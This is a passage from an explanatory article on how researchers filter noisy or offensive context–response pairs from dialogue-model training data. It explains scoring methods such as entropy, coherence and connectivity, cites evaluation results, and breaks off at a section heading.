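# Filtering Training Conversations to Make Dialogue Models Safer

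## What is a training pair, and when is it untrustworthy?

A dialogue model is a neural network that writes the next reply in a conversation. It learns from recorded conversations, which its builders split into context–response pairs. Each pair contains the conversation so far and the reply that came next, which the model learns to produce. Datasets for open-domain dialogue, meaning conversation on any subject, contain millions or even billions of pairs, too many for anyone to read. Some of the replies are irrelevant, contradictory, empty or abusive, and the model will learn to imitate those too.

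Data filtering means finding such pairs automatically and removing or altering them before training. Between 2017 and 2021, researchers built filters for small open-domain chatbots. By 2025 and 2026, they had turned to filtering the conversations that developers use to fine-tune large language models. People filter to get better replies or less harmful ones, and a filter that improves quality may not reduce harm.

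### Learning by imitation

Vinyals and Le (2015), in *A Neural Conversational Model*, set out the basic recipe. The network reads the context one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one) and then predicts the reply one token at a time. During training the real reply is on hand, so the program can check how much probability the network gave to each token that actually came next, and adjust the network to raise it. The probability of a whole reply is the product of these steps:

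p(reply | context) = p(t₁ | context) × p(t₂ | context, t₁) × … × p(tₙ | context, t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

Maximum-likelihood training adjusts the model's parameters to make the recorded replies as probable as possible across all the pairs. Every recorded reply is used as a target, whether or not it was true, relevant or kind.

Suppose one context occurs 100 times in the data, and 30 of the recorded replies are "I don't know". A model that gives this reply probability q, and all other replies together 1 − q, fits the data best when 30 log q + 70 log(1 − q) is largest, which happens at q = 0.3. A model that imitates the data perfectly therefore answers "I don't know" 30% of the time. If a filter deletes 25 of those 30 replies, 5 of the remaining 75 are "I don't know", and the share falls to 6.7%.

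The dull reply may still be the most probable one after filtering. If the other 70 replies all differ, each now has a probability of only 1.3%, and a program that always outputs the most probable reply will keep answering "I don't know".

Real contexts seldom repeat this often. Csaky, Purgai and Recski (2019), in *Improving Neural Conversational Models with Entropy-Based Data Filtering*, counted 72,000 different utterances with replies in DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations, and 60,000 of them had only one recorded reply. But a network applies what it learns from one context to similar ones, and "I don't know" follows many different contexts. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, found the phrase in 0.45% of the sentences in their film subtitles, a high rate for a single phrase. When asked its name,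 their model ranked "I don't know" first, with an average log-probability of −0.91, against −1.55 for "My name is Robert". *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020) adds that dull replies are all similar, while interesting ones differ in many ways, so the dull ones end up with more probability.

Models learn abuse from their training data in the same way. Henderson, Sinha and colleagues (2017), in *Ethical Challenges in Data-Driven Dialogue Systems*, ran an automatic detector over a set of Twitter conversations and found offensive language in 3.63% of it. They then trained two dialogue models on those conversations and sampled replies at random according to each model's own probabilities. The detector marked 4.06% of one model's replies as offensive and 3.60% of the other's, close to the rate in the data. When the same models used beam search, which looks for highly probable replies, the rates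 fell to 0.21% and 0.48%.

Beam search favours common replies, and offensive replies were rare in these data, so the drop does not show that the model itself was fixed. The same preference helps "I don't know" reach the top of the list. We can therefore learn little from comparing a filtered model with an unfiltered one unless both choose their replies in the same way.

### Where the pairs come from

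Film subtitles were a popular early source of training pairs because they are plentiful and cover many subjects. The OpenSubtitles collection does not record who speaks each line, so Vinyals and Le treated each sentence as a reply to the one before. Often it is not a reply, because the same character is still talking or the film has cut to another scene. A better network cannot repair such a pair. Akama, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Filtering Noisy Dialogue Corpora by Connectivity and Content Relatedness*, asked people whether pairs from this collection were acceptable as dialogue. The raters accepted only half and clearly rejected more than a quarter.

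Social media sites record who answered whom. A Reddit discussion forms a tree in which each comment hangs from the one it replies to, and any path down the tree is a conversation. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *DialoGPT*, followed such paths to collect 147 million exchanges for Microsoft's chatbot of that name. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020) describes a similar procedure for the chatbot Meena. Its builders took each message as a response and up to seven earlier turns as its context, which gave them 867 million pairs after filtering. Replies collected this way belong to their contexts, but they can still be unsafe or confusing. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, applied a safety classifier, a model that labels text as safe or unsafe, to human replies from Reddit, and it flagged 16.5% of them. In some of Zhang and colleagues'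 comparisons, judges seemed to prefer replies from a version of DialoGPT to human ones. The researchers attributed this to human replies that were erratic or relied on internet memes the judges didn't know.

Paid crowdworkers produce much cleaner conversations. For Persona-Chat, described in *Personalizing Dialogue Agents* (2018), researchers paired crowdworkers, gave each a short invented profile ("I like to ski" is a typical line) and asked them to chat. ConvAI2 is a later version of this dataset whose writers were told to avoid toxic language, and Xu and colleagues' classifier flagged only 3.9% of its human replies. But the conversations are artificial. According to *Improving Personality Consistency in Conversation by Persona Extending* (2022), speakers in ConvAI2 tend to volunteer facts from their profiles without being asked. The dataset is also small. Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues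 list 131,438 training examples in *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)* (2019), less than a thousandth of the number DialoGPT had.

Developers have therefore often used both kinds. They pretrain the model, in the first and longest round of training, on an enormous, dirty collection, then fine-tune it on a small, careful one. Xu and colleagues' base model, BlenderBot, was pretrained on 1.5 billion Reddit examples and then fine-tuned on ConvAI2 and other crowdsourced sets. Logs of people's conversations with chatbots are a more recent source, and they aren't clean either. *Eagle* (2024) presents a dataset of biased, toxic and immoral utterances from real exchanges between users and ChatGPT.

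### Unreliable pairs and unsafe pairs

The first three pairs below are faulty pairs from *Identifying Untrustworthy Samples* (Shen, Zhan and colleagues, 2021). The first two come from film subtitles and the third from DailyDialog. Xu and colleagues give the fourth as an example of offensive training data.

| Context | Recorded reply | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| "A big nail should be put in your head." | "Who are they?" | unrelated |
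| "We met yesterday." "Oh, you're Thomas." "Yes." | "We haven't met." | contradictory |
| Any of: "There! You can see a window there."; "It's about an hour."; "You can buy a bus schedule in a news stand." | "I see. Thank you." | generic |
| "I hate everyone. Acceptable?" | "I accept that I hate you too." | abusive |

The first three pairs are unreliable because the reply is unrelated to the context, contradicts it, or would fit almost any context. A pair is also unreliable if its reply repeats itself, such as one from the subtitles that is just the word "No" eight times. The fourth pair is unsafe, meaning that its reply is offensive or harmful. "Untrustworthy" here covers both kinds, so it describes every pair a model should not imitate. Shen and colleagues, who combine seven quality scores into one filter, use the word only for unreliable pairs.

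A test for one of these faults can miss the other. "I accept that I hate you too" is fluent, stays on the subject and reuses the other speaker's words, so it is a good reply by most standards of relevance. "I see. Thank you" is harmless, so a safety classifier should not flag it.

Some pairs are hard to classify. The threat about the nail counts as unreliable because "Who are they?" doesn't answer it, but a filter that also checks the context might well remove the pair as violent. Whether a response is harmful can also depend on the context. "So are you!" is a pleasant reply to someone who has just called you kind, but in another of Xu and colleagues' examples it follows a remark that somebody is ugly.

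Removing bad pairs also will not remove every fault in a model. Vinyals and Le's subtitle model gave its job as lawyer, then as doctor when they reworded the question. This could happen even if every reply in the training data fit its context. The model learned from thousands of characters who were each consistent but had different jobs, and its training did not require it to settle on one.

### Two meanings of "safe response"

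The word "safe" can mislead readers of the older papers. In 2015, Li and colleagues used it for commonplace responses like "I don't know". Shen and colleagues still use it this way when they praise Csaky and colleagues' filter for promoting "less-safe response generation", meaning that the replies become less boring.

Xu and colleagues use "safe response" to mean a fixed, non-committal sentence that the chatbot gives when a classifier detects offensive language. The sentence, which begins "I'm sorry, I'm not sure what to say", is meant to avoid harm, though Li and colleagues would consider it dull. From here on, "safe" means "not harmful", and a "generic" reply is one that fits almost any context.

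### How researchers measure the result

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts real replies, so lower is better. It is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to each token. If a real reply has two tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Vinyals and Le's network had a perplexity of 17 on film subtitles, compared with 28 for an older method that looks only at the last few words. Perplexity depends only on how well a model predicts the test replies, so if those replies are abusive, a model can improve its score by giving abusive words higher probability.

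Other measures count the words that a model's reply shares with a reference, usually the reply a person gave. F1 balances the share of the model's words found in the reference against the share of the reference's words found in the model's reply. If the reference is "I have two cats" and the model writes "I have a dog", both shares are one half, and so is F1. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, also counts matching sequences of words. Of the three two-word sequences in "I have a dog", only "I have" matches.

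Word overlap with a reference reply is a weak measure of quality in conversation, where many different replies can be right. During the ConvAI2 competition, Dinan and colleagues found that a program that always answered "i am you to do and your is like" would score 19.6 out of 100 on F1, while the best real entry scored 19.5. DialoGPT scored higher than humans on BLEU. Zhang and colleagues suggested that a model that generates the most likely reply produces something near the middle of all the possible ones, which is closer to the references than any one person's answer. They did not take the score as a sign that DialoGPT converses better than people.

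Distinct-n measures the diversity of a set of replies by dividing the number of different words (distinct-1) or two-word sequences (distinct-2) by the total number. For example, "I don't know" and "I don't care" contain six words, four of them different, so distinct-1 is 0.67. Csaky and colleagues warn that the score falls as the test set grows, even for human replies, because the total keeps rising while fewer new words appear. Scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same test data.

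The flag rate is the share of a model's replies that a safety classifier labels unsafe. Xu and colleagues gave their models 2,000 contexts from each of two collections. Their model trained only on Reddit had a flag rate of 19.3% on the Reddit contexts, or 386 of 2,000 replies. The rate depends on the classifier. Henderson and colleagues had to correct for their detector mislabeling "killing a process", an ordinary phrase among programmers, as discriminatory language. Rates from different classifiers aren't comparable, so Henderson and colleagues' 3.63% for Twitter and Xu and colleagues' 16.5% for Reddit can't be used to rank the two sites.

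Finally, in a pairwise comparison, raters see the output of two models side by side and pick one. If they choose model A in 60 cases out of 100, A has a win rate of 60%. What the win rate measures depends heavily on the question raters are asked. Xu and colleagues asked which speaker the rater would prefer to talk to for a long conversation, which tests how engaging a model is, and had separate raters judge whether its replies were safe. Of all these measures, only the flag rate and direct human judgement of safety relate to harm, while the others relate to quality.

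### The choices every filter makes

The builder of a filter must first decide what to score. A list of banned words needs only the reply, but a test for relevance also needs the context. Early systems often combined several tests. Zhang and colleagues' rules for DialoGPT removed offensive phrases and bland replies in the same pass, discarding any reply that contained an offensive phrase or in which 90% of the three-word sequences had occurred more than 1,000 times. Meena's rules dropped messages that were too short, too repetitive or potentially offensive. Combining tests is sensible, but you can't tell from the resulting model which rule improved it, or whether the gain was in quality or in safety.

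The next step is to choose a cut-off, the score or share of the data that determines which pairs are removed. A score that works for one dataset may not work for another. Csaky and colleagues, who score an utterance by how much the utterances paired with it vary, set their threshold at 1 for DailyDialog, 4 for a collection of film dialogue and 0.5 for Twitter. In their widest setting, these very different thresholds removed 12.2%, 14.1% and 10.0% of the pairs, respectively. A stricter cut-off removes more bad pairs but also more good ones.

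Rejected pairs are usually deleted, and the deletion can remove more than the pair itself. When Meena's builders removed a message, they also dropped every reply beneath it in the tree. Shen and colleagues mention an earlier system that kept doubtful pairs but gave them less influence on training. Xu and colleagues tested filters that delete offensive pairs, and also tried keeping the context and writing a new reply. In their version of the last pair in the table, the model learns to answer "I hate everyone" with an offer to change the subject.

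## How can a program tell that a reply does not fit its context?

The filters that researchers built between 2017 and 2020 used statistics computed from the conversations alone, with no human labels. Each filter judged fit by an indirect measure, such as whether the reply shared vocabulary with its context, so it made mistakes when that measure did not match the actual fit.

### Replies close to a model's most common output

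Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2017), in *Data Distillation for Controlling Specificity in Dialogue Generation*, used a trained model to find the generic replies. They trained a network on 45.2 million pairs from film subtitles, generated replies to a million contexts with it, and listed every reply that came up more than 100 times. Then they compared each reply in the training data with that list. The part of the network that reads text turns a sentence into a vector, a list of numbers, and sentences with similar meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures this. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If L is the list of common replies, the score of a training reply e is its cosine with the closest reply on the list:

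R(e) = max cos(e, e′), over all e′ in L

They deleted the 8–10% of pairs with the highest scores, trained a new network from scratch on the rest, and repeated the process until they had eight networks. The last one learned from 22.8 million pairs, about half of the original data.

The process is repeated because deleting the most common reply lets the next most common one take its place. Suppose people choose apples 30% of the time, oranges 25%, and three kinds of berry 15% each. A model that always outputs the most likely fruit outputs apples. If you delete the apples from its data, it outputs oranges, and it outputs a berry only once both are gone. Something similar happened with the subtitles. "I don't know what you are talking about" made up 145,575 of the first network's million replies. After one round of deletion the most common reply was "I'm not in the mood" (54,227), after two rounds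 it was "I'm not an idiot" (41,139), and after three it was "I'm not from around here" (30,378). The top reply became rarer each time, but it was always a stock phrase.

Distinct-1 rose from 0.65% for the first network to 3.10% for the eighth, while perplexity rose from 33.2 to 37.2. Some of the rise in perplexity was unavoidable, because the test conversations still contained the generic replies that the later networks had rarely seen. Human judges compared replies to 200 contexts and preferred the second network to the first in 62% of cases. They did not rate the later networks individually, and Li, Monroe and Jurafsky warn that these produce more confusing or irrelevant replies. When asked what had caused an explosion, the first network replied "I have no idea", while the seventh named a "meteor disturbance".

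A generic reply is sometimes the right one, so the researchers trained another model to pick which of the eight networks should reply to each context, rather than use a single cut-off. It picked the unfiltered network for 16% of contexts, typically vague ones. Judges preferred the selected replies to the unfiltered network's by 64% to 28%, with 8% ties.

The lists of common replies are also relevant to safety, though the researchers did not measure it. After one round of deletion the list includes "you're a dead man" (7,837 times), and after three rounds it includes "you're a goddamn liar" (8,573 times). Nothing like this appears among the unfiltered network's 15 most common replies, two of which are apologies. Bland replies are mostly harmless, so removing them raises the share of rude replies in the data.

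This method also does not use the context, so it deletes "I don't know" even after a question that nobody could answer, and it keeps a colourful line even when it belongs to a different scene.

### Shared vocabulary

A coherence filter compares the reply with its context. In *Better Conversations by Modeling, Filtering, and Optimizing for Coherence and Diversity*, Xu, Dušek and colleagues (2018) did this with word vectors. A program learns these vectors from which words tend to appear near each other, so "kitchen" and "stove" get similar vectors. They added up the vectors of the words in the context, did the same for the reply, and took the cosine of the two sums. They left out names, punctuation and very common words. In their example, after two people have agreed to start with the kitchen, "Specifically the stove" is a coherent reply and "Let's go for a walk" is not.

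The scores in their film subtitles had a mean of about 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.22. They set the cut-off at 0.68, roughly two standard deviations above the mean. If the scores followed a normal curve, only 2.5% of pairs would pass, which makes this by far the strictest of the early filters. They drew 2 million training pairs from those that passed and another 2 million at random from the whole collection of 65 million. Because the sets are the same size, the amount of data cannot explain a difference between the resulting models. However, the experiment doesn't show whether 2 million selected pairs are better than all 65 million, which someone deciding whether to filter would want to know.

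Training on the filtered data made an ordinary network's replies much more varied. On unfiltered test conversations, the share of distinct replies rose from 25.6% to 92.7%, and BLEU rose from 1.32 to 1.79. The coherence score rose from 0.293 to 0.758, but this is weak evidence because the researchers had used the same score to select the training data. They report gains on every measure for every model, but their own figures include exceptions. For one of their more elaborate models, the version of BLEU that counts single words fell from 17.08 to 15.52. The researchers had no human ratings.

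In the researchers' examples, pairs that score above 0.9 mostly repeat a word, as when "You call this a town?" follows a remark about being new in town. They described pairs that score between 0.4 and 0.6 as coherent but dull, and the cut-off removes these along with the nonsense. Csaky and colleagues objected that many good replies do not resemble their context at all, so it isn't obvious why deleting them should help.

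### Entropy

Csaky and colleagues instead counted what follows what. If an utterance s appears in the data with several different replies t, and p(t | s) is the share of each, the entropy of those replies is

H(s) = −Σ p(t | s) log₂ p(t | s)

If an utterance has four equally frequent replies, each has a share p = 1/4. Since log₂ 1/4 = −2, each reply contributes −1/4 × (−2) = 1/2 bit to the utterance's entropy. The total is 2 bits, the number of yes-or-no questions needed to pick out one of four possibilities. If an utterance always gets the same reply, p = 1 and log₂ 1 = 0, so its entropy is 0 bits.

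The filter can use this number on either side of a pair. "What did you do today?" has many different replies, so filtering on the context side deletes the pairs in which it is the context. On the reply side, the program computes the entropy of the contexts that come before a reply. "I don't know" follows all sorts of remarks, scores high, and goes. The third option is to delete a pair if either side exceeds the threshold. (The paper's terms are easy to mix up: "target entropy" means the entropy of the replies to a context, and it determines what the context-side filter deletes.)

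An utterance that occurs n times cannot have an entropy above log₂ n. In DailyDialog, 87% of utterances have an entropy of exactly 0, nearly always because they occur once. The filter therefore keeps a reply that has nothing to do with its context as long as both lines are rare. It can detect generic lines and contexts that almost any reply could follow, but it cannot detect an unrelated pair.

Exact counting also treats "How are you, Nancy?" and "How are you, Steve?" as different utterances. The researchers tried grouping similar sentences first and computing entropy over the groups, but one group contained more than 5,000 sentences that did not belong together, and exact counting worked better.

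They trained a Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on DailyDialog after deleting 5.6% of the pairs by context, 7.0% by reply, or 12.2% by both. They then computed 17 automatic measures on unfiltered test data. Filtering by reply improved every measure except distinct-1. The average reply grew from 8.6 to 10.9 words, and single-word BLEU rose from 0.142 to 0.161. Filtering by context lowered BLEU slightly, to 0.139. The gains on film dialogue and Twitter were smaller.

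Results on the Twitter data give reason to doubt these measures. Csaky and colleagues also scored replies drawn at random from the training set. On BLEU with two-word sequences, the random replies scored 0.075, the two filtered models 0.074, and the unfiltered model 0.067. A measure that ranks random replies highest can hardly show whether a reply fits its context. The researchers pointed out this problem and left human evaluation to later work.

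### Connectivity and relatedness

Akama and colleagues used human raters both to check the filter and to judge the model trained on the filtered data. To design the filter, they started from the questions other researchers ask people when evaluating dialogue. Two common ones were whether the reply follows on from the context and whether it is on the same topic. They built a score for each.

The connectivity score looks for phrases that go together across a pair, such as "why" in the context and "because" in the reply. With software made for machine translation, the researchers extracted 68,891 such phrase pairs from the subtitles. Normalised pointwise mutual information measures how much more often a phrase f in the context and a phrase e in the reply occur together than chance would predict:

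nPMI(f, e) = log [p(f, e) / (p(f) p(e))] ÷ −log p(f, e)

Normalized pointwise mutual information (nPMI) is 0 if two phrases are independent and 1 if neither ever occurs without the other. Suppose "where is" appears in 1% of contexts, "at" in 2% of replies, and both in 0.1% of pairs. By chance, both would appear in 0.02% of pairs, so they occur together five times as often as expected, and nPMI is log 5 ÷ log 1,000, or about 0.23. The program multiplies this by the share of the context that "where is" takes up and the share of the reply that "at" takes up. For a four-word context and a three-word reply, that gives 0.23 × 2/4 × 1/3 ≈ 0.04. It then adds up the results for all the known phrase pairs it finds, ignoring negative values.

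The relatedness score is the cosine between sentence vectors, much as in the coherence filter, with negative values set to zero. The program divides the connectivity and relatedness scores by their averages over the whole dataset and adds the results, so an average pair gets 2. "He told me so", followed by "Oh, he did, huh?", has a relatedness of 0 but gets 2.21 from connectivity alone, and raters gave it 4.8 out of 5. A filter based only on shared subject matter would have removed it. The pair from the previous section about a nail in the head gets 0.74, and raters gave it 1.2.

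Five crowdworkers rated each of 200 pairs. The combined score agreed only loosely with their ratings, with a Spearman's correlation of 0.38 (1 means two rankings have the same order, and 0 means they are unrelated). Bad pairs seldom got high scores, but good pairs often got low ones. Of the 77 pairs that people rated 4 or higher, 27 fell in the lower-scoring half, so deleting that half would lose about a third of the good pairs. Some of the 27 had no visible link between context and reply, and the raters had apparently imagined a situation in which the exchange made sense. The researchers considered the loss acceptable because they started with 79 million pairs. It would be harder to accept with a small dataset such as DailyDialog.

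They then deleted about half of the data, trained a Transformer on the remaining 40 million pairs, and had crowdworkers rate its replies to 100 contexts. For comparison, they repeated this with the entropy filter and with a filter from machine translation. In the table, a reply counts as acceptable if its average rating was 3 or higher.

| Filter | Correlation with ratings of training pairs | Acceptable replies from the model |
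|---|---|---|
| None | – | 62% |
| Entropy, context side | −0.12 | 75% |
| Entropy, reply side | 0.05 | 35% |
| Translation filter | 0.30 | 68% |
| Connectivity only | 0.20 | 81% |
| Relatedness only | 0.30 | 80% |
| Connectivity and relatedness | 0.38 | 85% |

The rise from 62 to 85 acceptable replies in 100 is too large to be chance. The results for the combined score and for either of its parts differ by only four or five replies, which could easily be chance. The correlations are stronger evidence for combining the two.

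Filtering by reply-side entropy, the best version in the original study, did worse here than no filter. The resulting model's replies averaged 18 tokens, against 9 for real ones. Long utterances tend to have low entropy, so deleting the high-entropy half of the data probably left long, unusual lines. The original study deleted only 7% of its data when filtering on the reply side. When Akama and colleagues deleted only 10% of a Japanese subtitle collection, filtering by reply-side entropy raised the share of acceptable replies from 61% to 66%, and filtering by their own score raised it to 73%. The damage in English seems to come more from deleting half the data than from using entropy.

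Their filter did not eliminate generic replies. The model answered "Which is where exactly?" with "I don't know" both with and without filtering. But when given "Because we want to keep him safe", the unfiltered model replied "I don't know what you're talking about", while the filtered one replied "We need to get him out of here". Across the test set, filtering raised the number of different two-word sequences in the replies from 238 to 853, even though the deleted half of the data was as diverse as the half they kept. Their filter sets the weights of its two scores by a simple rule, whereas Shen and colleagues later used learned weights for seven scores.

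### Keeping the doubtful pairs

A low score is often wrong, as the 27 good pairs show, and even a poor pair may contain something worth learning. Several researchers therefore kept the whole dataset and changed how they used it.

Shang, Fu and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Converse with Noisy Data*, gave each pair a weight w, which multiplies its term in the training objective:

loss = −Σ w × log p(reply | context)

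Deleting a pair is the same as setting w to 0. If 30 of 100 recorded replies to a context are "I don't know" and each has a weight of one fifth, together they count as 6 replies out of 76. A model that fits the weighted data perfectly then gives "I don't know" a probability of 7.9%, down from 30%, and every pair stays in the training data.

The weights come from a second network, which reads a context and a reply and outputs a score between 0 and 1. The researchers trained it without human labels. They showed it each context with its real reply and with another drawn at random from the data, and adjusted it until the real reply scored higher by a set margin. Stock phrases come up often in random draws, so this should lower their scores too. The method relies on real replies being better than random ones on average, which is plausible even for messy data. The reply "Destined to be alone forever?"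 to "But I still love Beijing very much" scored 0.18. The researchers rescaled the weights to average 1 in every batch, which kept the overall strength of training the same.

Shang and colleagues tested this weighting on 1.3 million pairs from Douban, a Chinese discussion site. Six volunteers rated replies to 100 messages on a scale from 0 to 2. With weighting, the average rating rose from 1.09 to 1.20, and the share of replies given the top rating rose from 23.8% to 32.2%. The volunteers agreed with one another only moderately. The study compared weighting with ordinary training but not with deleting the low-scoring pairs, so its results do not show that keeping those pairs is better than deleting them.

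Cai, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Data Manipulation*, argued that the real problem is a shortage of good pairs, which neither deletion nor weighting solves. In DailyDialog, only 12% of pairs scored above 0.6 on their measure of relatedness. Their system selects some pairs and adds paraphrases of them, made by replacing words with the help of a language model or by translating sentences into another language and back. It also weights every pair, old and new. After each update of the dialogue model, the system adjusts the paraphrasing and the weights so that the model better predicts a separate set of real conversations. The procedure does not check whether the replies in that set are good.

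Three graduate students compared replies to 100 DailyDialog messages. They preferred the system's replies to those of an ordinarily trained model by 45% to 13%, and to those of a model trained with the entropy filter by 41% to 12%. The rest were ties. Most of the improvement seems to come from the added paraphrase pairs. Distinct-1 was 2.05% for the full system, 1.82% without weights and 1.15% without those pairs. BLEU was higher without weights, at 0.51 against 0.36 for the full system.

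Cai and colleagues also ran the older weighting method and the entropy filter on the same data, the closest thing to a direct test of weighting against deletion. On DailyDialog, weighting gave more diverse replies (distinct-1 of 0.73% against 0.65%) and deletion gave a higher BLEU (0.206 against 0.188). An ordinary model that used neither method beat both on these two measures (0.90% and 0.216), though it did worse on some others. Researchers may not get the best results from their rivals' methods, but these scores suggest that a gain in one laboratory may not carry over to another network or another version of the data.

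Noisy replies can also be used as reference material. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Pan More Gold from the Sand*, searched the training data for conversations that resembled the current one and added up to eight of their replies to the model's input. The search leaves out the pair being trained on, to keep the correct answer out of the input. With 100,000 training pairs from Reddit, F1 rose from 5.2 to 10.4 and perplexity fell from 25.5 to 22.7. Human raters' average for how often a reply made sense and was specific rose from 48% to 56%.

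Random replies in the same place gave no benefit. F1 stayed at 5.2, and perplexity rose slightly to 25.7. When Wang and colleagues discarded retrieved replies with very low matching scores, F1 improved from 9.8 to 10.4. The noisy data therefore contained useful information, but it helped more after irrelevant replies were filtered out. They filtered only the search results and did not try deleting bad pairs from the training set, so their results don't show which approach works better.

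### Scoring whole conversations

All these methods date from a time when a small network learned most of what it knew about conversation from the filtered pairs. A large language model already writes fluent, relevant replies before developers fine-tune it, and the faults that concern them are often spread over many turns. *Data Selection for Multi-turn Dialogue Instruction Tuning* (Li, Zhang and Ye, 2026) describes conversations that drift from the user's request, end in long stretches of small talk, or offer general advice where the user wanted steps to follow. A program that scores one pair at a time can miss all these faults.

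Some selectors score each exchange separately and combine the results. A simpler way is to have a large language model score the whole conversation out of 10. Li, Zhang and Ye compared both approaches with their own method, which first averages the vectors of the user's messages in each conversation and uses them to sort the conversations into 1,000 groups by subject. It then keeps half of each group, preferring conversations that are typical of the group but unlike those already chosen. Without the grouping, the most common kinds of request could crowd out the rare ones.

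Next, a language model with 8 billion parameters rates from 0 to 2 how well the form of each answer suits the question, and the program drops conversations that average below 1. The same model lists the entities (things and names) mentioned in each turn. An answer's score is the share of its entities that the user has already mentioned, plus the share that no earlier answer contained. If an answer mentions four entities, of which the user has already mentioned two and earlier answers contained only one, it gets 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25. An answer with no entities, such as "I see. Thank you", gets 0. The first share measures relatedness, as the old scores did, and the second penalises repetition. The program keeps the conversations with the best averages in each group as the final set.

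The researchers selected 10,000 conversations from a general collection of 54,456 and used them to fine-tune the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and Qwen3. Their method had the best average rank among ten options, which included random selection, all the data and no fine-tuning. The margins were small. On one benchmark, MT-Eval, GPT-4o scored the Llama model an average of 8.16 out of 10 with their selection, 8.09 with all the data, 8.04 without fine-tuning and 8.00 with a random 10,000. The study used no human judges, but a second language model's judgments matched GPT-4o's on 92% of individual comparisons.

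Results on TopDial, a benchmark of task-oriented conversations, are less encouraging. Fine-tuning on all the data lowered the Llama model's score from 7.12 to 6.61, and fine-tuning on selected data only matched the original 7.12. The Qwen model scored 7.71 before fine-tuning, 7.14 after training on all the data and 7.32 after training on selected data. No selection method matched the Qwen model's original score on this task. Selection did reduce the data needed on a banking collection, where training on 10,000 of 66,948 conversations enabled the model to mention the right entities almost as well as training on the full set (F1 of 0.351 against 0.354).

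GPT-4o also checked the conversations themselves for errors, comparing those that only the new method had chosen with those that only a rival method had chosen. The share of error-free conversations was 5 to 9.5 percentage points higher in the new method's set, and fewer conversations drifted off the subject. Contradictions were about as common in both sets. Li, Zhang and Ye suspect this is because their method keeps longer conversations, which have more room for inconsistency. The entity score could not catch contradictions, because a reply that denies what the user has just said still mentions the right entities.

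## How can several quality scores be combined into one filter, and do replies improve?

A filter built on one score misses any fault it does not measure. For example, the entropy filter misses unrelated replies, and a relatedness score misses contradictions. In *Identifying Untrustworthy Samples*, Shen and colleagues combined seven scores into one and used a search program to set each score's weight. Human judges clearly preferred the replies of the resulting models, but it is less clear how much of the gain came from the seven scores and their weights.

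### The seven scores

Specificity measures how rare the words of a reply are. If N is the number of replies in the data and N(w) is the number that contain the word w, the word's inverse document frequency is IDF(w) = log (N ÷ N(w)). The program rescales this so that the commonest word gets 0 and the rarest gets 1:

NIDF(w) = (IDF(w) − lowest IDF) ÷ (highest IDF − lowest IDF)

A reply's specificity is the average of its words' rarity scores. Suppose a collection has 1,000 replies, the most common word appears in 500 of them, and the rarest appears in one. A word that appears in 100 replies then scores log 5 ÷ log 500, or 0.26.

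Repetitiveness is the share of words in a reply that have already appeared earlier in that reply. The subtitle reply that consists of "No" eight times scores 0.875, because seven of its eight words are repeats.

Fluency is meant to capture grammar and readability. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, on dialogue and used it to compute P(r), the average log-probability of the tokens in a reply r. They then found F₅, the value that cuts off the lowest 5% of replies, and defined

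fluency(r) = 1 − max(F₅, P(r)) ÷ F₅

Both P(r) and F₅ are negative. If F₅ is −6 and a reply averages −3, its fluency is 1 − (−3)/(−6) = 0.5. All replies in the lowest 5% get 0, so a few very strange replies cannot stretch the scale.

Coherence uses the same formula, except that GPT-2 reads the context before it predicts the reply. A reply gets a high score if it is a likely thing to say at that point in the conversation. (The coherence filter described earlier compared word vectors, which Shen and colleagues call relatedness.)

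Relatedness is the cosine between the context's vector and the reply's vector. Each utterance's vector is a weighted average of its word vectors, where a word that makes up a share p of all text has the weight 0.001 ÷ (0.001 + p). A word that accounts for 5% of the text has a weight of about 0.02, while a very rare word has a weight of almost 1.

Continuity is the same cosine similarity, measured between the reply and the utterance that follows it, on the theory that a good reply gives the other person something to answer. It is the only score that uses text from outside the pair.

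The consistency score uses RoBERTa, a language model already trained to classify whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. The score is 1 minus the probability of a contradiction. If the model assigns a 95% probability that "We haven't met" contradicts "We met yesterday", the pair scores 0.05.

A year earlier, *Learning from Easy to Complex* (Cai, Chen and colleagues, 2020) had used specificity, repetitiveness, relatedness and continuity to sort pairs by difficulty, without deleting any, so that a network could start with the easy ones.

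### Why the weights matter

Shen and colleagues write the combined score as S = wᵀφ. Here φ is the list of a pair's seven scores and w is a list of seven weights, so the formula means

S = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w₇φ₇

The filter sorts all the pairs by S and removes those at the bottom. Suppose it uses only specificity and coherence, and must remove one of three pairs:

| Pair | Specificity | Coherence | S with weights 1 and 1 | S with weights 2 and 1 |
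|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.6 |

With equal weights, the filter removes B, whose reply is unusual but doesn't follow from its context. If specificity counts double, the filter removes A instead, whose reply is likely but dull. Only the ratio of the weights matters, so weights of 4 and 2 give the same ranking as 2 and 1. A score for which high values are bad, such as repetitiveness, can have a negative weight.

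In film subtitles, more specific replies tended to score lower on fluency and coherence. Shen and colleagues used Kendall's τ to measure how closely any two of the seven scores agree. It is 1 if two scores always put pairs in the same order, −1 if they always put them in opposite orders, and 0 if they are unrelated. Specificity had a τ of −0.45 with fluency and −0.33 with coherence. Ignoring ties, −0.45 means that if you pick two pairs at random, the one with the more specific reply has the less fluent reply about 73% of the time. GPT-2 assigns high probability to common phrases, so "I don't know" scores as fluent, and it scores as coherent after almost any question. Most of the other scores were nearly unrelated to one another, so each adds information that the others lack, which is a reason to include them all.

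Akama and colleagues' fixed rule makes their two scores equally large on average, but equally large scores may not be equally useful for training a dialogue model. Shen and colleagues instead chose the weights by their effect on the model.

### Searching for the weights

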